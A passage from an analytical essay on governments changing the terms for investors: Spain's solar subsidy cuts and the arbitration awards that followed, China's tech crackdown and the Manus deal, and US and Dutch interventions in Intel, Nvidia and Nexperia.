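The companies also argued that Spain had defeated their legitimate expectations, meaning expectations that a government has created and an investor has reasonably relied on. The majority held that an investor cannot expect general rules to stay the same unless the state has made a specific commitment, such as a stabilisation clause. A decree did not count as a specific commitment just because it applied to a limited group, and official promotional material titled "The Sun Can Be Yours" did not count either. Spain's Supreme Court had ruled in 2005 and 2006 that the government could change payments for renewable energy,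 and the arbitrators thought that anyone investing in 2009 should have known this.

Investors could still expect Spain to avoid changes that were unreasonable, disproportionate or against the public interest. The 2010 measures passed this test because they kept the tariff in place. The time limit may have helped some owners. Under the original terms, a plant received the full tariff for 25 years and 80% of it afterwards. Under the final version of the limit, it received the full tariff for 30 years and then nothing. If inflation is ignored, this left an owner worse off only if the plant ran for more than about 31 years. The arbitrators doubted that the plants would last beyond 30 years, and most of the land leases ran for 25.

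*Dissenting Opinion of Prof. Dr. Guido Santiago Tawil* agrees with the test for expropriation but argues that general legislation can create legitimate expectations if a state designed it to attract investors and those investors met its conditions.

### Why Eiser and NextEra won

Eiser's tribunal awarded the investors €128 million in May 2017 over the 2013 reform. The arbitrators accepted that Spain could change its rules, but held that the treaty protected the essential features that investors had relied on when they made long-term investments. Spain had replaced the whole system and destroyed nearly all the value of Eiser's investment. The arbitrators considered *Charanne* a different case because the 2010 measures had done much less damage. They also decided that the treaty's exception for taxes prevented them from ruling on the 7% levy, so taxation was a gap in the investors' protection,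 as it was in the *Winstar* contracts.

In 2020 a review committee annulled Eiser's award because one arbitrator had not disclosed his professional connections with the investors' damages expert. The committee did not reject the award's reasoning about expectations.

The American energy company NextEra invested about €750 million in two solar projects through Dutch subsidiaries, and in 2019 a tribunal awarded the subsidiaries €290.6 million, according to LexisNexis (2025). PV Tech's *Spain ordered to pay €290m-plus over subsidy u-turn* reported that the projects were 49.9 MW solar thermal plants, and that the arbitrators found Spain had denied NextEra fair and equitable treatment and breached its legitimate expectations. NextEra had an advantage over Charanne because it could point to assurances from Spanish officials about its own plants.

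Much of the disagreement between *Charanne* and the later awards comes from the size of the cuts. Even the *Charanne* majority had said that a state must not suddenly remove the essential features of a scheme, and the 2013 reform arguably did that. But there was also a dispute over whether a general law can create an expectation or whether that takes a specific commitment. If it takes a specific commitment, the exemption in the 2007 decree gave investors little protection. If a general law is enough, investors may treat it almost as a contract, and a government that drafts a generous subsidy takes on an obligation it may not have intended.

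### Awards without payment

Spain has mostly refused to pay the awards investors have won against it. Sánchez de la Cruz (2026), in *Vergüenza internacional*, cites an International Law Compliance Institute index that listed 25 unpaid awards against Spain in September 2026, up from 22 a year earlier and more than against any other country. Spain owed about €1.75 billion on them, plus some €600 million in interest and costs. Venezuela had 24 unpaid awards but owed nearly ten times as much.

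Spain's main defence comes from European Union law. The EU's highest court has held that investors from one member state cannot use this kind of arbitration against another. A Swedish appeals court declared one award against Spain invalid for that reason, according to Chambers' *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (2025). The European Commission also regards paying these awards as state aid, a subsidy that needs its approval. It ordered Spain not to pay an award won by the infrastructure investor Antin, whether to Antin or to anyone who bought its rights. Jenner & Block's *European Commission Decision at Odds with International Arbitration Practice* notes that the reforms have led to more than 50 arbitrations, some brought by Japanese investors, to whom the objection to arbitration within the EU does not apply.

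This is the reverse of a commitment device, because an outside authority threatens to penalise Spain for paying compensation.

Courts outside the EU have generally sided with the investors. The Federal Court of Australia ordered Spain to pay about €469 million on four awards, including NextEra's. British and Swiss courts have also upheld awards, according to a survey by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. In October 2026 a Singapore court rejected Spain's appeal over a €291 million award (El Español, *Singapur rechaza recurso de España y confirma indemnización de 291 millones*, 2026).

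In the United States, a federal judge confirmed NextEra's award in 2025 and rejected Spain's argument that EU law prevented it from paying. The Supreme Court declined to hear Spain's case in June 2026, which cleared the way for other creditors, according to Law360's *Justices Decline Spain, Russia Sovereign Immunity Cases*. By October, American judges had ruled against Spain 13 times (El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026)). Economía Digital's *España suma cuatro nuevas condenas en EEUU* (2026) put the enforceable debt at about €935 million. Spain planned to keep contesting enforcement with arguments the Trump administration had raised (Law360's *Spain To Seek 2nd Chance In Award Enforcement Cases*).

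A creditor with a judgment against a state still has to find assets to seize, and embassies and other public property are generally immune. Creditors have therefore looked for commercial assets and income, including Spain's air navigation revenues, according to Euro Weekly News' *Multi-billion euro renewable arbitration claims linked to air navigation revenues in Spain* (2026). But in October 2026 a Belgian court ruled against one creditor, Blasket, and Spain recovered €75.7 million (Economía Digital's *España logra una victoria judicial en Bélgica por los laudos renovables* (2026)).

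Some of the original investors no longer hold their awards. Blasket won an American judgment for more than €106 million in a case that Eurus, part of the Toyota group, had started (Law360's *Spain Ordered To Pay Blasket Over €106M In Energy Dispute*). Buyers presumably pay well below face value for an unpaid award, so the company that built the plant recovers only part of it even if Spain eventually pays in full.

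In 2019 Spain offered existing owners a compromise. It cut the reasonable return to about 7.1% but let plants that predated the 2013 reform keep 7.398% until 2031. Owners who had sued had to give up their claims or awards to qualify. The awards probably gave investors some leverage, although the offer restored none of the original tariff.

### Did the treaty solve the hold-up problem?

The Energy Charter Treaty did not deter Spain, even though Spain is a rich country that has courts and owns property abroad. The treaty had been in force for more than a decade when Spain began cutting guaranteed solar payments, and Spain made deeper cuts after the first investors filed claims in 2011.

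The most likely reason is that the penalty was small and late. Spain owes roughly €2.35 billion on unpaid awards, including interest and costs, which is about what the photovoltaic tariff alone would have cost for one year, by the estimate above. Most Spanish owners could not use the treaty. Not paying the awards has also done little visible harm to Spain's credit. The yield on its ten-year bonds fell from above 7% in the summer of 2012 to below 2% in early 2015, as the euro crisis eased. Lenders seem to have treated the dispute with solar investors as separate from the government's willingness to repay its bonds.

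The treaty gave foreign investors claims that Spanish owners lacked, and those claims have become more valuable since the American rulings. Like ConocoPhillips, these investors got a debt they had to try to collect instead of the income they had expected.

Critics have the opposite worry, called regulatory chill, that governments will avoid good regulation for fear of arbitration. The Spanish reforms offer little support for this, since the government made its largest cuts while claims were already pending. The Netherlands also kept its ban on coal power from 2030 after two German utilities sued under the same treaty, and both later dropped their cases. Neither example rules out chill, because there is no record of the laws that officials never proposed. A poorer state, or one that could not cite the EU's legal objections to payment, might also be more cautious.

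Governments have been leaving the treaty, partly because it also protects coal and gas investments. Italy left in 2016; Germany, France and Poland in 2023; and Spain and the EU in 2025. Leaving does not cancel existing awards or pending cases, as Silván and Manzanedo point out. The treaty also still protects existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves, though EU members have agreed not to apply this rule among themselves.

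### The investors who came back

New investment in Spanish solar power nearly stopped after the cuts. The country had about 4,600 MW of photovoltaic plants at the end of 2013 and about 4,700 MW five years later. Capacity then grew to more than 30,000 MW by the end of 2024.

Investors' return to Spanish solar does not show that they forgive a broken promise within a few years, because they were no longer relying on the same promise. The price of solar panels had fallen so far that developers in a January 2021 auction accepted an average of about 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 42 to 44 cents for most plants in 2007. Many other developers sold their electricity on the open market or signed long contracts with private buyers, so they had no subsidy for the government to cut, although it could still tax their profits.

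The pause from 2013 to 2018 is also hard to interpret. Spain had stopped offering support to most new plants and already had more generating capacity than it needed, so few developers would have built even if they had fully trusted the government. The cuts therefore risked little investment that Spain wanted at the time. By the time it wanted more solar power, cheaper panels had made its guarantee much less important.

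## China's internet, tutoring and AI companies

Unlike the foreign investors in Spanish solar plants, a Chinese company that loses its business to a new national policy has almost no way to sue. Since 2004 China's constitution has protected lawful private property and required compensation for expropriation, but no Chinese court can strike down a law or a central government order for violating it. The internet companies that grew rich in the 2000s and 2010s relied on official tolerance instead. Many raised foreign money through offshore holding companies that had contracts with the Chinese business but did not own it. This structure got around China's limits on foreign ownership, and for years the government let it continue without clearly endorsing it.

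### The crackdown of 2020 and 2021

Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, also controlled Ant Group, a payments and lending company. In November 2020 Ant was due to raise about $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest share sale in history. The securities regulator approved the sale on 21 October. Three days later, Ma accused Chinese banks in a speech of thinking like pawnshops and regulators of holding back innovation. On 2 November officials summoned him and two Ant executives and published draft rules for online lending. The next day, two days before trading was to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale. It cited the meeting and the changed rules, which might mean that Ant no longer met the listing conditions.

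The draft rules would have required an online lender to fund at least 30% of any loan it made jointly with a bank. Ant had arranged about 2.15 trillion yuan of loans but kept only about 2% of them, or 43 billion yuan, on its own books, while banks and other investors supplied the rest. If the 30% minimum had applied to all of these loans, Ant would have needed to fund about 645 billion yuan.

People who had ordered shares got their money back, so the loss fell on Ant's existing owners. In 2023 Ant offered to buy back some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, 75% below its valuation in the cancelled sale.

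In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for forbidding merchants to sell on rival platforms. The fine was 4% of Alibaba's domestic revenue in 2019, and the law allowed up to 10%. Alibaba's shares rose on the next trading day, presumably because investors had expected worse.

The tutoring companies fared much worse. In July 2021 the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, ordered companies that taught school subjects to children in the first nine grades to become non-profit. They could no longer teach at weekends or in school holidays, raise money on the stock market or take foreign investment. Officials said they wanted to reduce the pressure on children and the cost to parents. By late 2022, according to the government, about 4,900 of 124,000 tutoring centres remained. New Oriental, one of the largest companies, laid off 60,000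 people and began selling farm produce in online broadcasts. It returned to profit within two years through other lines of business.

| Date | News | One-day fall in US-listed shares |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2020 | Ant's share sale suspended | Alibaba, which owned a third of Ant: 8% |
| 24 December 2020 | Antitrust investigation of Alibaba announced | Alibaba: 13% |
| 23 July 2021 | Tutoring order leaked | New Oriental: 54%; Gaotu: 63%; TAL: 71% |

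The December fall cost Alibaba's shareholders about $90 billion, over 30 times the eventual fine. By October 2022 the shares had fallen about 80% from their peak two years earlier, but pandemic lockdowns, higher interest rates and new competitors also contributed. The one-day falls are therefore better evidence of what the government's actions cost.

The state also acquired small stakes with unusual rights, known as golden shares. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and appointed one of its three directors. State investors bought similar stakes in subsidiaries of the social network Weibo and of Alibaba. Such a stake takes hardly any of the profit, but it gives the government a say in decisions about what hundreds of millions of people see.

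The crackdown also seems to have discouraged investment in younger companies. Ke Rong, Daniel Sokol, Di Zhou and Feng Zhu found that the antitrust guidelines China issued for internet platforms in February 2021 reduced venture investment in the start-ups most exposed to them. This is roughly what the theory of expropriation predicts, but investment may have fallen because start-ups lost their richest potential buyers rather than because confidence in the government fell. Alibaba and its rival Tencent had been among the biggest backers of Chinese start-ups, and a company under investigation is likely to make fewer acquisitions.

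### Correction or control

Officials presented these measures as overdue regulation, and for Ant and Alibaba they had a reasonable case. A lender that passes on 98% of its loans has little reason to care whether borrowers repay, as the American mortgage crisis of 2008 had shown. Alibaba's exclusive contracts would also have risked breaking European competition law, under which a fine of 4% of revenue is not extreme.

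The rival explanation is that the Party was weakening people who had become powerful enough to defy it. The timing fits, because the securities regulator had approved Ant's sale days before Ma's speech and Ant's loans had not become riskier since. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Xi Jinping, China's leader, personally decided to stop the sale. Later events also fit. Ma largely disappeared from public view, and in January 2023 Ant announced that his share of its votes would fall from more than 50% to about 6%, which was not necessary to make its lending safer. Around the time Xi was calling for "common prosperity", Alibaba and Tencent each pledged 100 billion yuan to social causes, more than five times Alibaba's fine.

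Neither explanation covers every case. Regulators had begun to tighten online lending before Ma spoke, so the speech may have affected the timing of the rules more than their content. The tutoring companies were no threat to the Party, and their treatment looks like social policy by a government that did not have to consider shareholders' losses. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, offers a third explanation in *High Wire* (2024). She argues that Chinese agencies tend to leave a new industry alone while the leadership favours it, then compete to show their zeal once the leadership turns against it.

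The choice between these explanations has limited importance for an investor. A company can avoid provocative speeches and try to stay out of risky lending, but the tutoring companies lost a legal and popular business within days. Germany's utilities, by contrast, had a court that made parliament pay for part of their loss.

### The 2025 assurances

By 2023 the government wanted private investment again, because the property market had slumped and growth was slow. On 17 February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing and told them the Party's support for private business would not change. Ma sat in the front row with the founders of several technology companies. A week later Alibaba said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years.

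The Private Economy Promotion Law then took effect on 20 May. Article 2 puts the promotion of the private economy under the Party's leadership, and Article 3 gives private companies equal legal status with all others (National People's Congress Standing Committee, *中华人民共和国民营经济促进法*, 2025). The law also bans enforcement for profit, according to Chen's *China's new private sector law takes aim at 'profit-driven' enforcement*. Local authorities short of money had been fining companies from other regions or seizing their assets.

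*China's New Private Economy Promotion Law* (Horsley, 2025) examines how a company could use these promises. Under the law, new rules may not apply retroactively, agencies may not collect unlawful fees or fines, and officials who break the law face personal sanctions. The government must compensate a company if the public interest requires it to change a specific commitment it made to that company. But the law does not require compensation when a general policy change destroys a company's expected profits. Horsley thinks the 2021 tutoring order was arguably an indirect expropriation of this kind.

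The government would therefore probably owe no compensation if it issued the same order today. The order broke no specific commitment to any company. The ban on retroactive rules would not help companies either, because the order dealt with future lessons. The law makes much the same distinction as the *Charanne* tribunal did, but a domestic company cannot appeal to an outside tribunal.

Enforcement is also a problem. A company can complain to officials or sue an agency, but Chinese administrative courts do not hear suits against orders of general application. Horsley notes that even when companies can sue, they rarely do, because they want to stay on good terms with their regulators. An earlier draft would have required the State Council and local governments to report regularly to legislators on how they were treating private business, but the final version dropped this requirement without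 explanation.

Foreign investors have somewhat more protection on paper. China has promised compensation for indirect expropriation in more than 150 investment agreements, so, as in Spain, a foreign investor may have a claim that a local owner lacks.

Some scholars are more hopeful. *How the Private Sector Promotion Law Reshaped China's Property Rights Protection Framework* (2025), a law-journal article from Macau, argues that the law turns protection from a policy that officials could withdraw into a guarantee that courts can enforce. That may prove right for the disputes most private companies face, such as those with a county government over an unpaid bill or an illegal fine. It is less convincing for decisions by the national leadership. *China in Transition*, published by the Japanese research institute RIETI, points out that the constitution makes public ownership the foundation of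 the economy, and an ordinary law cannot change that.

Investment has recovered only in some sectors. Private fixed-asset investment fell by 0.1% in 2024 and by 3.1% in the first nine months of 2025, by the end of which the law had been in effect for four months. Much of the decline came from the property slump, and private investment outside property still grew slightly. Technology did far better, with Alibaba's shares roughly doubling between the start of 2025 and October, although they remained well below their 2020 peak. The assurances may have contributed to this rise, but so did DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up whose AI model had impressed investors worldwide in January, before Xi's meeting.

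### Manus

In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion. Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with many steps. A Chinese team had founded the company, then moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut its staff in China. According to Fortune (2025), Meta promised that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop operating in China.

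China's commerce ministry said on 8 January 2026 that it would assess Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus. In March officials summoned two of Manus's founders to Beijing, questioned them about the rules on foreign investment and told them not to leave the country, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The foreign ministry said it knew nothing about this. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that the commission's one-line statement gave no reasons.

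Officials banned the deal under security-review rules in force since 2021. The rules cover purchases that give a foreigner control of a Chinese business in "key technologies", among other fields, and let officials reverse a deal. Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI. He thinks officials treated the move to Singapore as only a change of form, because the technology, the founders and much of the data came from China. They may also have seen it as an attempt to escape review.

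In August a group of Manus's former investors bought the company back from Meta for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). Tencent became the largest shareholder and took over the former stake of Benchmark, an American venture capital firm that did not take part in the buyback.

Meta therefore got back about what it had paid, but Manus had grown in the meantime. WinBuzzer's *Manus Backers Seek Meta Buyback as Revenue Surges* (2026) put Manus's annual revenue rate at $400 million to $500 million, up from about $100 million. Meta had paid roughly 20 times revenue, and at that multiple Manus would have been worth $8 billion to $10 billion by the time of the buyback. This estimate is crude, since few buyers would have paid that much for a company in legal trouble. But it suggests that Meta lost most of the gain, much as British Marconi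 missed the radio boom.

### Foreign money and founders' passports

Then in April, officials told several other AI companies to refuse American capital unless they had explicit approval, according to Bloomberg's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026). Reuters' *China to curb US investment in tech companies, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) names the start-ups Moonshot AI and StepFun, and adds that regulators had decided on similar limits for ByteDance. A US rule restricting American investment in Chinese AI and chips had already taken effect in January 2025, so China is not responsible for all of the lost capital.

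By May leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek had to get approval before travelling abroad, according to Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). In September the government extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

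A published regulation on leaving the country, in force since 15 September, is narrower than the reported travel approvals. It lets ministries stop citizens from leaving if they have broken rules such as export controls in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security (Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). The same article limits bans for other offences to between six months and three years, but sets no limit for this one. Officials must give written reasons unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Han Kun Law Offices (2026), a Chinese law firm, advises that nobody may be stopped from leaving merely because of their job or employer. The reported travel approvals do apply to people because of their jobs, so if the reports are accurate, the regulation does not describe the restrictions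 that AI specialists live under.

These restrictions weaken a company's bargaining power with the government. An AI company consists largely of skilled people and software, which can leave the country, unlike the copper mines in Vernon's bargain. Manus tried to use that freedom by moving to Singapore. By controlling who may leave and who may buy the company, the government makes an investment in it harder to recover.

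None of this clearly breaks the 2025 law. Manus had no specific commitment from the government, the review rules predate the law by four years, and no official has taken over an AI company or its profits. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that Beijing has little reason to do so. It can already steer companies through licences, procurement and access to computing power, and a nationalised laboratory might lose its best researchers. In Opp's terms, the state could earn only a small share of the profit on its own.

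But the restrictions go against the broader message that private owners could now plan with confidence. Founders and venture investors make most of their money when they sell, and they get less if the richest foreign buyers cannot bid. The agency that blocked the Manus deal and told start-ups to refuse American money was also one of the law's main drafters, according to NPC Observer's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Promoting the Private Economy* (2025). So far the assurances have been most reliable for people who keep their money and companies in China. Tencent, for example, got a larger share of a fast-growing business. Founders with ambitions abroad, however, have a reason to leave early in their careers, before officials in Beijing consider them important.

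## Intel, Nvidia and Nexperia

China stopped the sale of Manus by refusing to permit it. Since 2025, the American and Dutch governments have used permits, grants and emergency powers to take money from chip companies or gain control of them, without nationalising any. Intel gave the US government about a tenth of its shares, Nvidia agreed to give the US government part of its revenue from China, and Nexperia's Chinese owner lost control of the company.

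### Intel's grant agreement

The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided more than $52 billion to subsidise chipmaking in the United States, and Intel became its largest beneficiary. In November 2024 the Commerce Department agreed to pay Intel nearly $7.9 billion towards factories in four states. Intel would receive the money in stages as it reached milestones, and would share some of a project's cash flow with the government if that cash flow exceeded agreed thresholds. Under a separate programme, Secure Enclave, the government promised Intel about $3 billion to make military and intelligence chips.

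The main agreement gave the government no shares. That December, Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, told investors the agreement was "ironclad", but said Intel would work with the new administration if it wanted adjustments. By late June 2025, Intel had received $2.2 billion and requested another $850 million it had already earned, according to *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026), a shareholder's lawsuit over later events.

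President Trump told Congress in March 2025 to get rid of the CHIPS Act, and he set up an office to negotiate better deals than his predecessor's. Intel was in a weak position, having lost $19 billion in 2024. On 7 August Trump demanded that its new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Tan visited the White House four days later, and Trump said afterwards that he had asked Tan for 10% of Intel.

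*'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes notes and minutes that emerged in the lawsuit. A Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, warned Zinsner against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. The directors recorded that the proposed terms were unattractive, but approved a deal two days later, on 22 August.

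### The terms

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, and a second *Form 8-K* from the following week set out what the two sides exchanged.

| | Terms |
|---|---|
| Money | $5.7 billion in unpaid grants at once, and $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave on that programme's existing conditions |
| Shares | 433.3 million, or 9.9% of the company, at an average of $20.47 each |
| Warrants | The right to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 within five years, but only if Intel's stake in its foundry (chip manufacturing) business falls below 51% |
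| Votes | The government votes with Intel's board, except on matters such as ending or harming the company's relationship with the government |
| Conditions dropped | Milestones, cash-flow sharing, and workforce rules beyond what the law requires |

The warrants make it expensive for Intel to sell its factories. If Intel had sold them in early November 2026, when its share price was about $55, the warrants would have let the government buy shares for $8.5 billion less than their market value. Intel also put 158.7 million of the government's shares in escrow, to be released as the Secure Enclave money arrives. If some of that money never arrives, for whatever reason, the government still gets half of the corresponding shares without paying for them.

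Intel warned investors that Congress, a court or a later administration might decide the deal was unauthorised and void. The Commerce Department could also change the terms on its own to comply with new federal laws, and no other part of the government had promised to leave the deal alone. Intel earned 76% of its 2024 revenue abroad, where having the US government as a major shareholder could bring extra regulation. It also worried that other governments might try to turn their grants into shares.

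### A fair price or a forced renegotiation

The government can reasonably argue that it paid a fair price. A private investor who put $8.9 billion into a struggling company would expect shares in return. Intel also received immediate cash in place of payments that depended on milestones, some of which had just become harder to reach because it had slowed construction in Ohio. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) complained that Trump had given Intel the money without meaningful conditions.

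Whether the price was fair depends on how likely Intel was to get the grants anyway. A few days earlier, the Japanese investor SoftBank had agreed to buy new Intel shares at $23. At that price, the government's stake would be worth about $10 billion. If Intel had no chance of getting the grants without the deal, the government paid $8.9 billion for those shares, a discount of about 11%. If Intel had a 50% chance, the deal raised its expected funding by only about $4.4 billion. If Intel was certain to get the grants, it received nothing extra for the shares.

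The government was partly responsible for the uncertainty over whether Intel would be paid its grant. A debtor who threatens not to pay can make a debt look less valuable and then settle it for less. Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs, about as much as the whole grant, so its investment was sunk.

Intel could have refused the deal and, if the government then withheld the grants, sued for breach of contract, as the nuclear utilities did over spent fuel. If Intel had a 60% chance of winning the remaining $5.7 billion after eight years, that claim would have been worth about $1.6 billion at a discount rate of 10%. Under the deal, Intel got the $5.7 billion at once for shares worth about $6.3 billion at SoftBank's price, a loss of $0.6 billion. On these figures, the directors should have accepted only if the government's goodwill and the dropped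 conditions were worth at least $2.2 billion to Intel. That is possible, because Intel makes military chips and needs export licences. Shapiro had also told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers.

The deal therefore looks more like a renegotiation after the money was spent than an ordinary share sale, although Intel got something real in return. When Congress was debating the subsidies, Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed letting the government take equity, but Chen notes in *The Big AI State* that their amendment failed. If it had passed, Intel would have known before it built anything that the government could take a stake. Chen thinks the Intel stake arguably departs from the act.

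The Pentagon's July 2025 deal with MP Materials, a rare-earths producer, was closer to that model. The Pentagon paid $400 million of new money for 15% of the company. It also offered a loan and a minimum price for some products, and promised to buy magnets for ten years. Officials relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president support the production of important industrial materials.

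### Gains and lawsuits

The government's Intel stake was worth about $61 billion when the share price peaked in June 2026 and about $24 billion on 6 November, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026). The lower figure is nearly three times what the government paid. Other shareholders gained too, because the price had more than doubled since the deal, but they gave up about a tenth of the gain. It is hard to tell how much of the rise the government's support caused.

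Intel had no trouble raising private money a year later, selling $23 billion of new shares in August 2026. Before announcing the sale, Tan called the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who approved but did not buy any shares, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026). Shareholders have since sued over a one-day fall of nearly 29% in the share price, but The Straits Times' *Intel sued by shareholders following 29% stock plunge* (2026) reports that they accuse Intel of hiding weak computer sales, which is unrelated to the government's stake.

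Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, has sued over the stake itself. He argues that no law lets the government acquire the shares, that Intel got only what it was already owed, and that the directors gave in to extortion. He also objects to the voting agreement because it gives the directors control of the government's votes. He wants the court to cancel the shares. The Commerce Department moved the case from a Delaware state court to a federal one in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026), and a hearing was due on 10 December.

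Intel's lawyers are defending the deal, arguing that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate payment. Intel has also agreed that the government, having paid the $5.7 billion, owes it nothing more under the main grant agreement, so it has given up the kind of contract claim that protected the thrifts in *Winstar*.

### Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia designed its H20, a less powerful AI chip, to comply with American limits on exports to China. On 9 April 2025 the American government told the company that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China too. Nvidia (2025) recorded a $4.5 billion charge for chips and purchase commitments that it could no longer use. Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the next quarter.

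The government began issuing licences in July, and in August Trump announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD could sell such chips to China if they gave the government 15% of the revenue. The government would have received $1.2 billion a quarter on quarterly sales of $8 billion. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, presented the arrangement as a model for other companies, according to Fortune.

Nvidia told investors that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving the 15% share but had published no regulation requiring it, according to Capital Brief (2025). The company warned that a request for payment could expose it to lawsuits and help competitors that did not have to pay. Officials also had little to collect at first, because Nvidia had sold no H20 chips to China in the quarter that ended in July and the Chinese government was urging local companies not to use them.

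### A tariff in place of an export tax

A formal rule would have faced a serious constitutional problem, because Article I forbids Congress from taxing exports. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a harbour charge of 0.125% on the value of exported cargo. The government called it a fee for using ports, but the justices held that a fee must match the service the exporter receives. A charge of 15% of revenue would be very hard to defend as the cost of processing a licence. The government could argue that Nvidia was paying voluntarily, but an exporter has little choice if it will lose its licence by not paying.

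In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time for a 25% share. The government collected its share as a tariff by having the chips pass through the United States on their way to China, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains. Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan, so the government could describe the charge as a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows.

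The tariff is much easier to defend legally, though a court could still treat it as an export tax. American customs law has long let many importers reclaim nearly all the duty on goods they re-export. A tariff designed to raise money from chips bound for China has much the same effect as a tax on exports.

The H200 arrangement raised less money than its terms suggested. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that very few H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in Nvidia's next reported quarter, a 25% share of which would be about $600 million. The government issued new export rules on 16 November. The next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*). It left Chinese data-centre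 sales out of its forecast even though it still had American approval (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

The government has also influenced who runs Nvidia, though it owns no special stake in the company. The chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 amid reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. On 22 November Trump publicly called for his return, and the board reinstated him the next day (Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Nvidia said that senior officials had given the board their views and that it was confident Huang posed no security risk. A board would have good reason to consult the government about such a risk. But Trump had called for the removal of Intel's chief executive 15 months earlier, so directors at both companies now know that the president takes an interest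 in who they choose as chief executive.

### Nexperia

The Dutch government took control more openly. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes huge numbers of simple chips for cars and electronics. Its owner is Wingtech, a Chinese company whose founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 to give himself the power to block or reverse the company's decisions. He feared Zhang was moving technology and production out of Europe.

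Some of Nexperia's managers also went to court. In early October the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles disputes within companies, suspended Zhang. It also put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a custodian's management, so Wingtech still owned the company but could no longer run it.

China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70% of its chips. Carmakers around the world soon ran short of parts. China began allowing some exports again in November, and on 19 November Karremans suspended his order. The court's measures remained in place, and in February 2026 the judges kept Zhang suspended and ordered an investigation into how Nexperia had been run.

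*Who Can Control Our Firms?* (Adão and Kooi 2026) mentions Nexperia as an example of a wider trend and offers a theory of why governments restrict foreign ownership. In its model, a factory may depend on services from a foreign head office that a conflict would cut off. The more damage the cutoff would do, the more the foreign government can demand in a crisis. Companies ignore this leverage when they choose their owners. The host government cannot limit the dependence directly, because nobody can prove in court how much a factory relies on its head office, so it limits foreign ownership instead.

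They test the theory on American reviews of foreign investment. Two measures explain 53% of the differences among manufacturing industries in how strictly the United States regulates foreign ownership: military demand for an industry's products and the industry's reliance on inputs that are hard to specify in a contract. This fits their model, although officials might be strict with the same industries for simpler reasons, such as fear of spying.

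The Dutch authorities could replace Nexperia's chief executive in days, but the company would still depend on its packaging plants in China. The minister's order therefore gave China a reason to use the bargaining power those plants already provided. Karremans gave up his emergency powers within two months, but the court's restrictions lasted longer and did not depend on a minister's willingness to face Chinese retaliation.

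### Payment for permission

Nvidia and Intel kept their managers and agreed to what the government wanted. Suppose Nvidia makes a chip for 30 and sells it for 100. Its profit is 55 if the government takes 15% of the revenue, and 45 if it takes 25%. Without a licence Nvidia sells nothing, so it should accept any share below 70%. If it has already made the chips and cannot sell them elsewhere, it should accept an even larger share, because the 30 is already spent.

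The government can collect such a payment, like a special tax, without being able to run the business. Nvidia's engineers still design the chips, and Huang helped arrange the H200 deal. The government can also ask for control instead of money. In 2025 it approved Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel only after receiving a golden share with a veto over some of the company's decisions. By 2026 officials were also considering stakes in AI companies.

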